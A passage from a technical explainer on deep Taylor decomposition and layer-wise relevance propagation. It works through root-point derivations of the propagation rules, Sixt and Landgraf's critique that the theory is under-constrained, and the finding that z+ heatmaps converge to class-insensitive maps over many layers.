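They worked the method out on a network with one hidden layer, whose ReLU neurons have biases of zero or less and whose output is the sum of their activations. At the top, the relevance to be divided is $\sum_j a_j$. Activations cannot be negative, so the only root is the point where they are all zero. All the derivatives are 1, and each hidden neuron receives its own activation as relevance. As a function of the inputs, its relevance is then simply the neuron itself:

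$$R_j=\max\Big(0,\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j\Big).$$

An inactive neuron has nothing to pass down. For an active neuron this function is linear, with the weights as its derivatives, until it reaches zero. An expansion around the point where it first reaches zero therefore has no higher-order terms. (The ReLU has a corner exactly there, so the derivation uses the derivative from the active side.)

To find such a point, choose a search direction $v$ and move from the input along the line $\tilde x=x-tv$. The sum inside the ReLU falls steadily and reaches zero at $t=R_j/\sum_i w_{ij}v_i$. Inserting this into the first-order terms gives the general DTD rule:

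$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=w_{ij}(x_i-\tilde x_i)=\frac{w_{ij}v_i}{\sum_{i'}w_{i'j}v_{i'}}\,R_j.$$

An input's share is the part of the neuron's decrease to zero that comes from changing that input. The shares add up to $R_j$ for any direction that reaches a root, so conservation follows from the derivation. The bias affects where the root lies but does not appear in the denominator.

Each direction produces a rule. The table lists the directions for the main rules and the root points they lead to for the example neuron from the previous section. That neuron has inputs (3, 2), weights (1, −1) and no bias, so its output is zero wherever the two inputs are equal.

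| Rule | Direction $v_i$ | Root point | Distance from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²-rule | $w_{ij}$ | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.71 |
| Bounded-input rule, range 0 to 4 | $x_i-l_i$ for positive weights, $x_i-h_i$ for negative | (2.4, 2.4) | 0.72 |
| z⁺-rule | $x_i$ for positive weights, 0 for negative | (2, 2) | 1.00 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | $(1+\gamma)x_i$ for positive weights, $x_i$ for negative | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.58 |
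| LRP-0 | $x_i$ | (0, 0) | 3.61 |

The root points explain why the rules treat the second input differently. The z⁺-rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights. The first input falls from 3 to 2, so that it no longer exceeds the second, and the second input receives no relevance because it does not change. LRP-0 lowers both inputs to zero. Lowering the first reduces the neuron's total by 3 and lowering the second raises it by 2, which gives the scores 3 and −2.

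LRP-ε can also be derived this way, although its reference point is not a root. Samek and colleagues obtain the rule by shrinking the inputs to a fraction $\varepsilon/(a_j+\varepsilon)$ of their values. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the worked neuron's reference point is (0.6, 0.4). Its output there is still 0.2, which equals the relevance that ε absorbed in the previous section.

### What selects a root point

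The Taylor expansion alone does not favor any of these rules, so choosing between them requires additional criteria. Any division of the worked neuron's relevance into $s$ and $1-s$ has a root point, $(3-s,\,3-s)$. The same is true of every active neuron in the one-layer network. If the shares $s_i$ add up to $R_j$ and inputs with zero weight receive nothing, the point with coordinates $x_i-s_i/w_{ij}$ is a root whose first-order terms are those shares. At a single neuron, almost any division that conserves relevance can therefore be obtained from a Taylor expansion.

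Montavon and colleagues require the root point to lie in the input domain, the set of inputs that the layer could receive. If ReLUs feed the layer, no coordinate of the root point can be negative. For the worked neuron, this only rules out values of $s$ above 3, so every root in the table is allowed. But it excludes some divisions that other rules produce. With inputs (3, 1), the αβ-rule with $\alpha=2$ gives scores of 4 and −2, whose root point is (−1, −1), which no ReLU layer can produce. Samek and colleagues list the αβ-rule as outside the DTD framework except when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$.

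The other criterion is that the root should be close to the actual input. If the inputs can take any real value, the nearest root lies in the direction of the weights, which uniquely gives the w²-rule. In a restricted domain, the nearest root may be inadmissible. For example, a neuron with inputs (3, 1) and weights (1, 1) has its nearest root at (1, −1), which is inadmissible if inputs can't be negative. Since finding the nearest admissible root can be difficult, Montavon and colleagues search only along a line segment that is guaranteed to lie in the domain and contain a root. For ReLU inputs, the segment runs from the actual activations to the point where every input with a positive weight is zero. This gives the z⁺-rule.

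The z⁺-rule therefore uses the nearest root on a chosen segment, which may not be the nearest root in the domain. On the worked neuron, (2.5, 2.5) is admissible and closer than (2, 2), so choosing the nearest root in the domain would give scores of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. However, searching only the segment leads to a simple formula and guarantees that no score is negative. It also suits the building example, in which a good root point removes information. The point (3, 3) is as close to the input as (2, 2) and would give all the relevance to the second input, but it brings the neuron's output to zero by adding evidence against the neuron, whereas (2, 2) removes some of the evidence for it.

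Samek and colleagues also explain the rules' behaviour in practice by how close each root is to the data. They attribute LRP-0's noise to its root at the origin, which is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation, and the better behaviour of LRP-ε and the γ-rule to roots closer to the data. The distances in the table fit this account, but closeness can't be the only consideration, because the w²-rule has the closest root and ignores the input values when it divides relevance. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to pick the root.

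### From one layer to a deep network

In the one-layer network, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation. In a deep network, relevance is a function that also depends on everything above the neuron, through both the forward pass to the output and the backward pass to the neuron. Expanding this function exactly would bring back the difficulties of expanding the whole network, so Montavon and colleagues replace it with a simpler function called a relevance model.

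One of the two relevance models is a small network trained to predict a neuron's relevance from the activations below it. It has a single hidden layer, like the network described above, and negative biases that depend on relevance in the upper layers, so a feature can count only if it is relevant to those layers. The one-layer rules apply to it directly, and relevance is conserved up to the prediction error. The drawback is that these models must be trained before anything can be explained.

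The training-free relevance model avoids this by assuming that relevance is the neuron's activation times a positive constant, $R_j=a_jc_j$. Moving the constant inside the ReLU gives

$$R_j=\max\Big(0,\sum_i a_i\,w_{ij}c_j+b_jc_j\Big),$$

which is again a ReLU neuron, with all its weights and its bias multiplied by $c_j$. Montavon and colleagues, in their 2017 tutorial, call it a relevance neuron. It reaches zero at the same points as the original neuron. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the general rule and cancels, so the one-layer rules carry over unchanged and nobody has to compute a root point.

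The step can be repeated one layer lower only if the relevance there is also an activation times a constant. At the output this holds, with a constant of 1. As the previous section showed, when the z⁺-rule divides a layer's relevance, each neuron below receives its activation times a coefficient, $R_i=a_ic_i$. This coefficient cannot be negative, but it is not strictly constant, because it contains the ratio $a_j/z_j^+$ for each neuron above, and that ratio depends on $a_i$. The developers argue that the dependence is weak because two nested sums dilute it (Samek et al., 2016). The activation $a_i$ is one of many terms in the totals of each neuron above, and $c_i$ adds up the effects over all those neurons.

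The dilution argument is persuasive only when a neuron has many inputs and none of them dominates. Suppose a neuron receives 100 positive contributions of 1 and negative contributions totalling −50. The ratio $a_j/z_j^+$ is then 0.5, and doubling one positive contribution raises it only to 0.505. In the worked neuron, which has two inputs, doubling the first raises the ratio from 1/3 to 2/3.

The expansion requires the coefficient $c_j$ to stay constant all the way to the root point, but moving there changes many activations at once. For the neuron with 100 positive contributions, the z⁺-rule's root point halves them all, and the same inputs also feed other neurons that help determine $c_j$. The dilution argument makes it plausible that $c_j$ stays approximately constant when a single activation changes, but it does not bound the error for larger changes.

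In the 2015 version, the training-free model requires the z⁺-rule in every layer except the lowest, which can use the w²-rule or the bounded-input rule instead. Samek and colleagues later extended the argument to LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ-rule. Their relevance model requires only that $c_j$ be constant, and under these rules $c_j$ can be negative. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases, $c_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$. This derivative is exactly constant within a linear region but can change abruptly at the region's boundary.

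### The other assumptions

Besides the product form, the derivation requires that the score being explained is never negative and that zero means the object is absent. The hidden neurons must be ReLUs, which are linear when active, so that the higher-order terms vanish. The z⁺-rule's root is admissible only if the activations entering a layer are nonnegative.

The biases must be zero or negative. Setting every input with a positive weight to zero leaves only the negative contributions and the bias, so a neuron with such a bias is inactive at that point and the segment must contain a root. A positive bias can keep the neuron active. If the worked neuron had a bias of 3, it would still output 1 at the end of the segment, (0, 2), and the z⁺ formula would correspond to the root (−1, 2), which lies outside the domain.

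Ordinary networks do not meet this condition. When Montavon and colleagues applied DTD to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that could receive relevance, and skipped the normalisation layers in the backward pass. For people who train their own networks, the 2017 tutorial recommends keeping biases zero or negative and using sum or average pooling instead of max pooling, so that LRP matches the theory more closely.

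### What the derivation achieved

DTD removed parameters that users had tuned. In the 2015 experiments, its heatmaps looked similar across networks and datasets, while LRP needed different settings in each case. For instance, the αβ-rule with $\alpha=2$ worked well on CaffeNet but tended to give overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and much negative relevance on the digits. But LRP's heatmaps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

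They also tested the training-free model on a digit network with two hidden layers, where it conserved relevance fully and gave heatmaps about as good as those of the trained model. This is encouraging, but it does not test whether $c_j$ is constant, because the rules they used conserve relevance either way.

The tutorial illustrates the gain in stability with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two non-negative inputs. Gradient×input assigns the whole output to the larger input, so the scores switch abruptly when the other input overtakes it. DTD with the z⁺-rule gives the larger input its value minus half the smaller one, and gives the smaller input half its own value. For inputs of 2 and 1, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. As the inputs become equal, the scores do too, without a jump. The drawback is that the smaller input receives relevance even though removing it would leave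 the output unchanged.

Deep Taylor decomposition also provides a theoretical basis for a rule previously supported by experimental results. In a long short-term memory network, the product of a gate and a signal is zero only when the signal is zero, because the gate's sigmoid function is never exactly zero. Samek and colleagues show that the nearest root, measured in the values before the activation functions, sets the signal to zero and leaves the gate unchanged. The signal therefore receives all the relevance, as in the rule that had performed best. The expansion is exact for a ReLU signal and approximate for the usual tanh signal.

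### How the developers have presented it since

The early claims were limited. The 2016 paper said that "some redistribution rules" can be viewed as resulting from DTD, and that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. The tutorial also said that the rules correspond to DTD in some cases, but it recommended the DTD rules as the default because they were stable and well understood theoretically.

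Samek and colleagues later went further, calling DTD the theoretical framework for LRP and counting this foundation among the method's strengths. They write that the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined" once they are connected to root points. In a 2022 publication quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, Holzinger and colleagues credited LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Fraunhofer HHI currently describes LRP as based on a conservation principle and as using the model's structure to decompose its prediction.

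## Where the deep Taylor derivation breaks down

If deep Taylor decomposition is sound, every share of relevance is a term in a valid Taylor expansion. In 2022, Sixt and Landgraf examined whether the expansions remain valid when applied layer by layer in a deep network. They analysed the exact recursion instead of the training-free relevance model, so their four propositions do not depend on that model's approximation.

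Let $a$ be the activations of a layer, $R_j(a)$ the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer above as a function of those activations, and $\tilde a^{(j)}$ the root point for that neuron. The recursion is

$$R_i(a)=\sum_j\left.\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\tilde a^{(j)}}\big(a_i-\tilde a_i^{(j)}\big).$$

It starts at the output, whose relevance is $f$, and ends at the input features.

As shown earlier, the z⁺-rule can assign positive relevance to an irrelevant input in the network $f=\max(0,x+y)-\max(0,x)$. The network's inputs are never negative, so its hidden activations are $h_1=x+y$ and $h_2=x$, and its output is always $y$, regardless of $x$.

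### Root points and linear regions

A first-order expansion takes the slope at the root point and extends it to the input. In a ReLU network the slope changes from one linear region to the next, so the expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if both points lie in the same region. The developers of DTD hoped that splitting the network into many simple functions would make good root points easier to find, but Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition is that splitting does not enlarge the region where a root point may lie.

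The proof starts at the output and moves down layer by layer. At the output, relevance is the output itself, so the two have the same linear regions. Each step down adds another ReLU layer, and a root point must be valid for the combined function. The added layer can split the existing regions but can't merge them.

This treats the relevance of a whole layer as one function, while DTD chooses a separate root point for each neuron. A single neuron's relevance can stay linear after another neuron has switched. In the two-neuron network of the first section, $f=2h_1+5h_2$ with $h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,2x_2-x_1)$. At $(3,1)$, the z⁺-rule reaches the first neuron's root point by lowering $x_1$ to 1. This switches on the second neuron, and the output at $(1,1)$ is 5, higher than the original 4. The root point therefore lies in a different linear region of the network and can hardly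 represent an input without the evidence. But the first neuron's relevance, $2h_1$, has the same slope all the way to the root point, so its expansion is exact.

Sixt and Landgraf accept such root points for the one-layer network, where they call any point valid if the neuron is active there. The condition is harder to avoid in a deeper network, because a neuron's relevance also depends on the neurons above it, and moving to the root point can switch some of those on or off.

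### Fixed root points lead back to the gradient

The next two propositions come from one calculation. To expand $R_i$ in the layer below, one needs its derivatives. The product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial a_k}=\sum_j\left.\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\tilde a^{(j)}}\left(\delta_{ik}-\frac{\partial\tilde a_i^{(j)}}{\partial a_k}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise. The product rule also produces a term with second derivatives, but in a ReLU network that term is zero within a linear region.

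Suppose the root points are locally constant, meaning that they stay where they are when the input moves slightly. The last term in the bracket is then zero as well. Adding up over $i$ shows that the total relevance has the same derivatives with respect to $a$ whether one totals it in this layer or in the layer above. At the top these are the derivatives of $f$, and the chain rule carries them down to the input. The second proposition follows:

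$$R_i(x)=R_i(\tilde x)+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

If the root point is the origin and the relevance there is zero, the attribution is gradient×input. For any other fixed root point, it is the gradient times the difference between the input and that point. In both cases, the expansions together contribute only the ordinary gradient, which DTD was supposed to improve on.

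Sixt and Landgraf consider it sensible to fix the root point within each linear region, since the search for a root is then needed only once per region. The theory also allows the root point to jump when the input crosses into another region, so it does not guarantee scores that are more stable than the gradient.

The formula assumes that all neurons in a layer share a root point. If each neuron has its own, $x_i$ still multiplies the ordinary derivative, but the amount subtracted is a mixture of the root points. This leaves more freedom than the proposition suggests, as the example below shows.

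### Root points that move with the input

Most DTD rules recompute the root point for each input. The root point's derivative then enters the bracket above and changes the relevance that the lower layers receive (the third proposition). Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of this derivative can change the relevance arbitrarily, and that DTD could therefore justify any explanation.

The network with the irrelevant input illustrates the effect. At $x=y=1$ the hidden activations are $(2,1)$, and the output $h_1-h_2$ is zero wherever $h_1=h_2$. If $(1,1)$ is the root point, the first hidden neuron receives a relevance of 1 and the second receives 0. The next step depends on how the root point would move if the input changed.

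- If it moves as the z⁺-rule prescribes, it is always $(h_2,h_2)$. The first neuron's relevance is then the function $h_1-h_2$, which equals $y$. Expanding this function gives all the relevance to $y$, whichever root is used.
- If it stays at $(1,1)$, the first neuron's relevance is $h_1-1$, or $x+y-1$. This is zero wherever $x+y=1$. The root $(1,0)$ gives all the relevance to $y$, but the root $(0,1)$ gives all of it to $x$.

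(The second neuron contributes nothing in either case, if its root in the second case is at $x=1$.)

The root point and the hidden relevances are the same in both cases at this input, and only the root point's derivative differs. Yet the fixed version allows an explanation that gives the entire output to an input the function ignores. It breaks none of the stated requirements, because all the points are possible inputs to their layers and the network has a single gradient for all positive inputs. (Some of the roots lie on the edge of that region, where DTD uses the slope from the active side, as it does elsewhere.)

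### Smooth activation functions

Linear regions have boundaries because a ReLU has a corner. Replacing it with softplus, a smooth approximation, removes the corner and might allow root points anywhere, but Sixt and Landgraf's fourth proposition shows that the second-derivative term, which was zero for ReLUs, is then nonzero. Each further expansion differentiates this term again, so a network with $n$ layers involves derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how chains of such derivatives behave.

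Making softplus resemble a ReLU more closely doesn't help, because its second derivative at the bend grows in proportion to the sharpness, and the higher derivatives grow faster. Softplus is also never exactly zero, so a softplus neuron has no exact root point, and its relevance can only come close to zero.

### Why the constant is not constant

In practice, people use the training-free model, which treats $c_j$ in $R_j=a_jc_j$ as constant. The Taylor expansion is exact for this model, but the real relevance function can differ from it.

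Sixt and Landgraf argue that $c_j$ can't be constant everywhere, since another input can produce a completely different output and therefore different relevance. At best it is constant within one linear region, where the gradient is constant too, as with LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases. But DTD does nothing to keep the root point inside that region, since it calculates the point from only one neuron's weights, bias and inputs.

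For the z⁺-rule, $c_j$ can vary even within one linear region. In the network with the irrelevant input, the first hidden neuron's relevance is $y$ and its activation is $x+y$, so

$$c_1=\frac{y}{x+y}.$$

At $x=y=1$, $c_1$ is 1/2. The training-free model holds it at that value, which replaces the true relevance function, $y$, with $(x+y)/2$. The two functions are equal at this input but have different slopes, and the shares depend on the slopes. The exact recursion gives $x$ a share of 0, while the frozen one gives it 0.5. The z⁺-rule's wrong score for $x$ therefore comes from treating $c_1$ as constant here, not from a badly placed root point.

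The developers argue in defence that sums over many neurons dilute the dependence of $c_j$ on any one activation. A wider version of the example tests this. Replace $x$ with 99 irrelevant inputs, so that the hidden neurons compute $x_1+\dots+x_{99}+y$ and $x_1+\dots+x_{99}$, and set every input to 1. The output is still $y$. The dilution works, since $c_1$ is 0.01 and doubling one of the irrelevant inputs only lowers it to about 0.0099. But the z⁺-rule gives each of the 100 inputs a score of 0.01, so $y$, the only input that affects the output, receives 1% of the relevance and the irrelevant inputs together receive 99%.

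The derivative of the product explains why dilution fails here:

$$\frac{\partial R_1}{\partial x_i}=c_1\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x_i}+h_1\frac{\partial c_1}{\partial x_i}=0.01-100\times0.0001=0.$$

Each input changes $c_1$ very little because many inputs feed the neuron, but the activation that multiplies this change is large for the same reason. The training-free model keeps only the first term, although this product, the second term, is just as large. One could also replace each hidden neuron with a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of the outgoing weight, which would widen the hidden layer without changing the input scores.

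This network is artificial because its positive and negative contributions cancel almost completely, and the error would be smaller with less cancellation. But the example shows that a weak dependence on each activation is not enough to justify treating $c_j$ as constant.

### Biases and the origin

According to Sixt and Landgraf, DTD requires non-positive biases mainly to guarantee that the origin is a root point of the network. They give a counterexample, a layer in which every bias is −1. At the origin, all its neurons are inactive, so the output and the gradient are both zero. An input with a positive output has a nonzero gradient, so it must lie in a different linear region from the origin.

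The neuron $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$ illustrates the consequence. Its output at $x=3$ is 2. Expanding around the origin attributes $0\times3=0$ of that output to the input, while expanding around $x=1$, with the slope from the active side, attributes all of it, $1\times(3-1)=2$.

The counterexample disproves the claim about the origin, but in the derivation of the z⁺-rule, the requirement still guarantees that each neuron has a root on the search segment. However, that root may lie outside the right linear region of the whole network.

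### The root-point experiment

To check how often the root points leave the region, Sixt and Landgraf built a network of three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, with ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. The weights were random and the biases non-positive. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1, calculated the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each input with its gradient at the root points. Their implementation agreed with the one in Captum, a widely used software library, to within $10^{-8}$.

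For the γ-rule with $\gamma=1$, the gradients matched at 38.7% of the root points. The first proposition requires 100%, which LRP-0, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule also failed to reach. At 13.85% of the γ-rule's root points, the network's output was identical to its output at the original input. Sixt and Landgraf remark that at least these points do not explain the output.

The measure can err in both directions. Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can have equal gradients too, so some matches may be false. The test also compares gradients of the whole network, so it would count the root point $(1,1)$ in the two-neuron example as a failure, although the expansion for that neuron is exact.

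The pseudocode in the appendix moves away from the input until the neuron's total has fallen by the neuron's relevance, whereas the derivation moves until the total reaches zero. The two points coincide only if relevance equals activation. If the experiment followed the pseudocode literally, some of the points it tested were not the ones DTD prescribes.

The experiment covers one small, untrained network. Sixt and Landgraf defend this by arguing, correctly, that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. They also expect deeper networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. But users of LRP would also want to know how wrong the scores become in a trained classifier. The share of misplaced root points doesn't measure this, because a root point just across a boundary where the slope barely changes causes little error in the scores.

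### Could the theory justify any explanation?

Sixt and Landgraf's harshest criticism is that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient". Taken literally, "anything" is too strong, because an input with no connection to the output can't receive relevance, and if every root point is a true zero, the scores must still add up to the output.

The input domain further limits how a neuron's relevance can be shared among its inputs. Suppose the neuron's relevance equals its activation and its inputs can't be negative. A root point can then lower an input only as far as zero, so an input with a positive weight never receives more than its own contribution $z_{ij}$, and one with a negative weight never receives less. If the neuron has only positive weights and no bias, only one set of shares is possible, because the shares must add up to the same total as the contributions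 and none may exceed its contribution. Negative weights or a negative bias make other sets possible. If its inputs have no upper limit, the example neuron of the previous section, with contributions of 3 and −2, could even pass down −7 and 8.

Keeping the root points inside the network's linear region can also remove this freedom. In the two-neuron network at $(3,1)$, the origin is the first neuron's only non-negative root in that region or on its edge. This root gives scores of 6 and −2, which again match gradient×input. The z⁺-rule's scores of 4 and 0 would require the root $(1,1)$, which is outside the region.

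In the network with the irrelevant input, the same restrictions exclude almost nothing. All positive inputs share one linear region, and the theory permits any split of the relevance between $x$ and $y$, including assigning all of it to either one. Requiring the nearest root doesn't determine a unique split. If one takes the nearest root at each step and holds it fixed, $x$ scores 0.75 and $y$ scores 0.25. If one instead recomputes the nearest hidden root as the input moves, $x$ scores 0 and $y$ scores 1.

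How much freedom the strict theory leaves depends on the network. For some networks it allows only the gradient's answer, and for others it allows answers that are plainly wrong. Satisfying DTD's conditions therefore does not show that an explanation is correct. This claim is weaker than Sixt and Landgraf's, but it is enough to undermine the derivation. In a later thesis, Sixt (2024) summarises the result more carefully, describing DTD as either under-constrained or reduced to gradient×input.

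People who apply LRP have to choose propagation rules by other means. Sixt and Landgraf note that the 2019 overview by LRP's developers recommends different rules for different layers based on rather vague properties, such as how far relevance spreads. It also advises asking the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand.

### The developers' side

The developers of LRP do not appear to have published a direct reply. The fullest defence of DTD is an earlier chapter by Samek and colleagues, which Sixt and Landgraf cite and which anticipates some of the objections. Samek and colleagues agree that Taylor expansion of a whole deep network is unreliable, and they present the relevance neuron as an approximation that works because relevance depends mainly on local activations. They add that in a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the input towards zero always gives a reference point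 in the same linear region.

Expanding around such a point gives only gradient×input, however, so it doesn't support the rules that depart from the gradient. LRP-ε is a partial exception, since its reference points lie on the same line towards zero and so stay in the region. But its coefficients contain the factor $a_j/(a_j+\varepsilon)$, which varies with the input, so treating them as constant is still an approximation.

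The two sides also disagree about the input domain. Samek and colleagues argue that LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ-rule suit layers with ReLU inputs because these rules' root points never have negative coordinates. Sixt and Landgraf object that some coordinates can become negative when relevance is large. Samek and colleagues have the better argument if the biases are not positive. The root point lies where the neuron's own total reaches zero, so multiplying the neuron's relevance by a constant does not move it. A positive bias can push the root point below zero, as in the z⁺-rule example of the previous section.

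Samek and colleagues also value DTD as a practical aid for designing rules for particular kinds of layer, such as the bounded-input rule for pixels. The critique largely does not apply to this use, because a designer can get a good idea from an imperfect theory and test it. But the tests then have to justify the rule. Samek and colleagues write that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation or of the axioms it should satisfy, so they did not claim to have derived the rules from one.

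Later users have not always kept the two roles apart. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) contrasts LRP's typically heuristic rules with DTD, which it says derives rules from Taylor expansions. It repeats the advice to choose root points according to the input domain, such as 0 to 255 for pixels.

### The derivation and the rules

A rule may still be valid when its deep Taylor derivation fails. LRP-0 still equals gradient×input in ReLU networks, because the proof of that equality needs no root points, and the γ-rule or the z⁺-rule might be justified in another way. The four propositions also do not imply that a rule's heatmaps are misleading. The theory allows both good and bad explanations, so its failure is not evidence against any particular one.

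This failure removes a reason to trust DTD-based explanations. Sixt and Landgraf list studies that used such explanations to validate a model of animal welfare, answer geoscientific questions and run user studies. They see no way to repair the theory and recommend methods with a simpler rationale, such as finding which information one can delete without changing the output.

Other evidence counts against some of the rules themselves. Gu, Yang and Tresp, who had examined DTD earlier, concluded from experiments and analysis that LRP's explanations do not discriminate between classes, and proposed a contrastive version of the method. In a replication on visual question answering, Sixt and Landgraf likewise found that z⁺ heatmaps were the same for a wrong answer as for the right one. They attribute this to the z⁺-rule's matrices, which Sixt and colleagues had shown converge to a simple form when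 multiplied through many layers.

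## What happens when the rules are applied through many layers

A propagation rule can divide relevance sensibly at every neuron and still lose information over many layers. With the z⁺-rule, the heatmap gradually stops depending on the class it is supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues traced this to a property of matrix products. Their argument uses no root points, so it would apply even if deep Taylor decomposition were sound.

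### The backward pass as a product of matrices

Under the z⁺-rule, neuron $j$ passes the fraction $z_{ij}^+/z_j^+$ of its relevance to neuron $i$ in the layer below. Let $Z_l$ be the matrix of these fractions for layer $l$, with a column for each neuron $j$ and a row for each neuron $i$. Multiplying a layer's relevance by its matrix gives the relevance one layer down, so the whole backward pass is

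$$R=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_L\,v\,f(x),$$

where $v$ again selects the class. No entry of the matrices is negative, and if the biases stay out of the denominators, every column adds up to 1.

The matrix entries depend on the image, because they contain activations, but not on the class. Choosing another class changes only $v$ and the score $f(x)$. The score rescales the map, or flips its sign if it is negative, and people usually normalise heatmaps before viewing them. The class can therefore change the picture only if the matrix product sends different vectors $v$ in different directions.

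A matrix of rank one gives every class the same heatmap, up to scale. It is the product of a column and a row, $c\,\gamma^\top$, so multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c$ times the number $\gamma^\top v$. Sixt and colleagues proved that products of non-negative matrices approach rank one as the number of factors grows, under conditions that many network layers meet.

Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons and the matrix

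$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit of relevance for class 1 starts as $(1,0)$ and becomes $(0.6,0.4)$ after one layer, $(0.52,0.48)$ after two and $(0.50016,0.49984)$ after five. Starting from class 2 gives the same numbers in reverse order. Each layer reduces the difference between the classes to a fifth of its previous value, and after eleven layers the two maps are indistinguishable in single precision. The total is 1 at every step, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

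### The shrinking cone

Column $j$ of the product $Z_1\cdots Z_l$ is the heatmap of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, the result of placing one unit of relevance on that neuron and propagating it down to the pixels. Propagation from a neuron one layer higher first divides the unit among the neurons of layer $l$, so that neuron's heatmap is a weighted average of theirs. Drawn as arrows, the heatmaps of layer $l$ span a cone that contains all the heatmaps of the next layer. In the example, the first layer's arrows are $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, and the second layer's are $(0.52,0.48)$ and $(0.48,0.52)$. The cone narrows with every layer until only one direction is left.

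The proof shows that the largest angle between any two columns shrinks to zero. Averaging can't increase this angle. If it settled at a value above zero, its cosine would have to keep growing by a fixed factor, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1.

This reasoning requires that the matrices are non-negative, their sizes stay bounded, no column is zero, and the sequence of matrices approaches a limit. The theorem also excludes limits in which two columns are orthogonal. When two non-negative columns are orthogonal, the corresponding neurons pass relevance to no common input, so their heatmaps need not become more alike.

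According to Sixt and colleagues, dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, satisfy the conditions. Convolutional layers are more complicated, because neurons at distant positions in the image share no inputs. If each filter covers only one position, each position converges separately. Larger filters overlap and mix neighbouring positions, so the whole map also converges, but more slowly.

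The theorem is asymptotic. It concerns an infinite product and gives no rate, while VGG-16 has sixteen layers of weights. A standard bound for matrices whose columns add up to 1 helps a little. Measure the gap between two relevance vectors by the sum of their absolute differences. One layer multiplies this gap by at most half the largest gap between two of its columns, which is 0.2 in the example. But if any two neurons in a layer share no inputs, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing for that layer. (Bounds on how large relevance values can become, one of the subjects of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), are a separate matter.)

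Sixt and colleagues simulated how fast a product of matrices converges, using random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16 and treating every filter as if it covered one position. With non-negative matrices, the product converged exponentially. After seven multiplications, its columns pointed in the same direction to within floating-point precision. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

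### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues used three tests and 200 validation images to check whether trained networks behave this way. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier with skip connections) and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs.

The random-class test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that is 1 for identical images. Several methods, including the z⁺-rule, the αβ-rule with $\alpha=2$, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, scored very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were so similar that the difference was visible only on a colour scale of thousandths.

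They also ran the randomization test on VGG-16, from the last layer to the first, and the methods fell into the same two groups. The first group's maps hardly changed even when some convolutional layers had random weights.

The third test measures convergence directly. It replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with two different random vectors, propagates both downward, and computes the cosine similarity between the results at each lower layer. If the product of the matrices in between has rank one, the two results are parallel and their similarity is 1. Sixt and colleagues call this measure cosine similarity convergence. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although the αβ-rule with $\alpha=5$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z⁺-rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network.

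In convolutional layers, the measure compares the vectors position by position. A value near 1 therefore shows that the class no longer affects how relevance is distributed among the channels at each position, but the class may still affect how much relevance each position receives.

Independent tests in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) agree with these results. The paper compared VGG-16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on PASCAL VOC photographs. It also used a pointing game on photographs with objects of several classes, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies on an object of the right class. A restricted version used the top-scoring class's map for every object in the picture, which should lower the hit rate if the maps differ between classes.

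| Method | Similarity, highest and lowest class | Hits with the object's own map | Hits with the top class's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| LRP-0 | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |

With the z⁺-rule, using the wrong class's map barely lowered the hit rate. The signed methods were somewhat more sensitive to the class, but their hit rates still fell by only about seven points. Khakzar and colleagues remark that the gradient's maps also look insensitive to the class on many images. Gibaru and Nyiri report that the rules differ on VGG-16 in how much their maps depend on the class.

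### An earlier explanation

Before the theorem was proved, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already found almost identical maps for different classes in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, they applied the z⁺-rule to these networks, with the bounded-input rule in the lowest layer. For each image they made four maps, one for each of the three most probable classes and one for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred.

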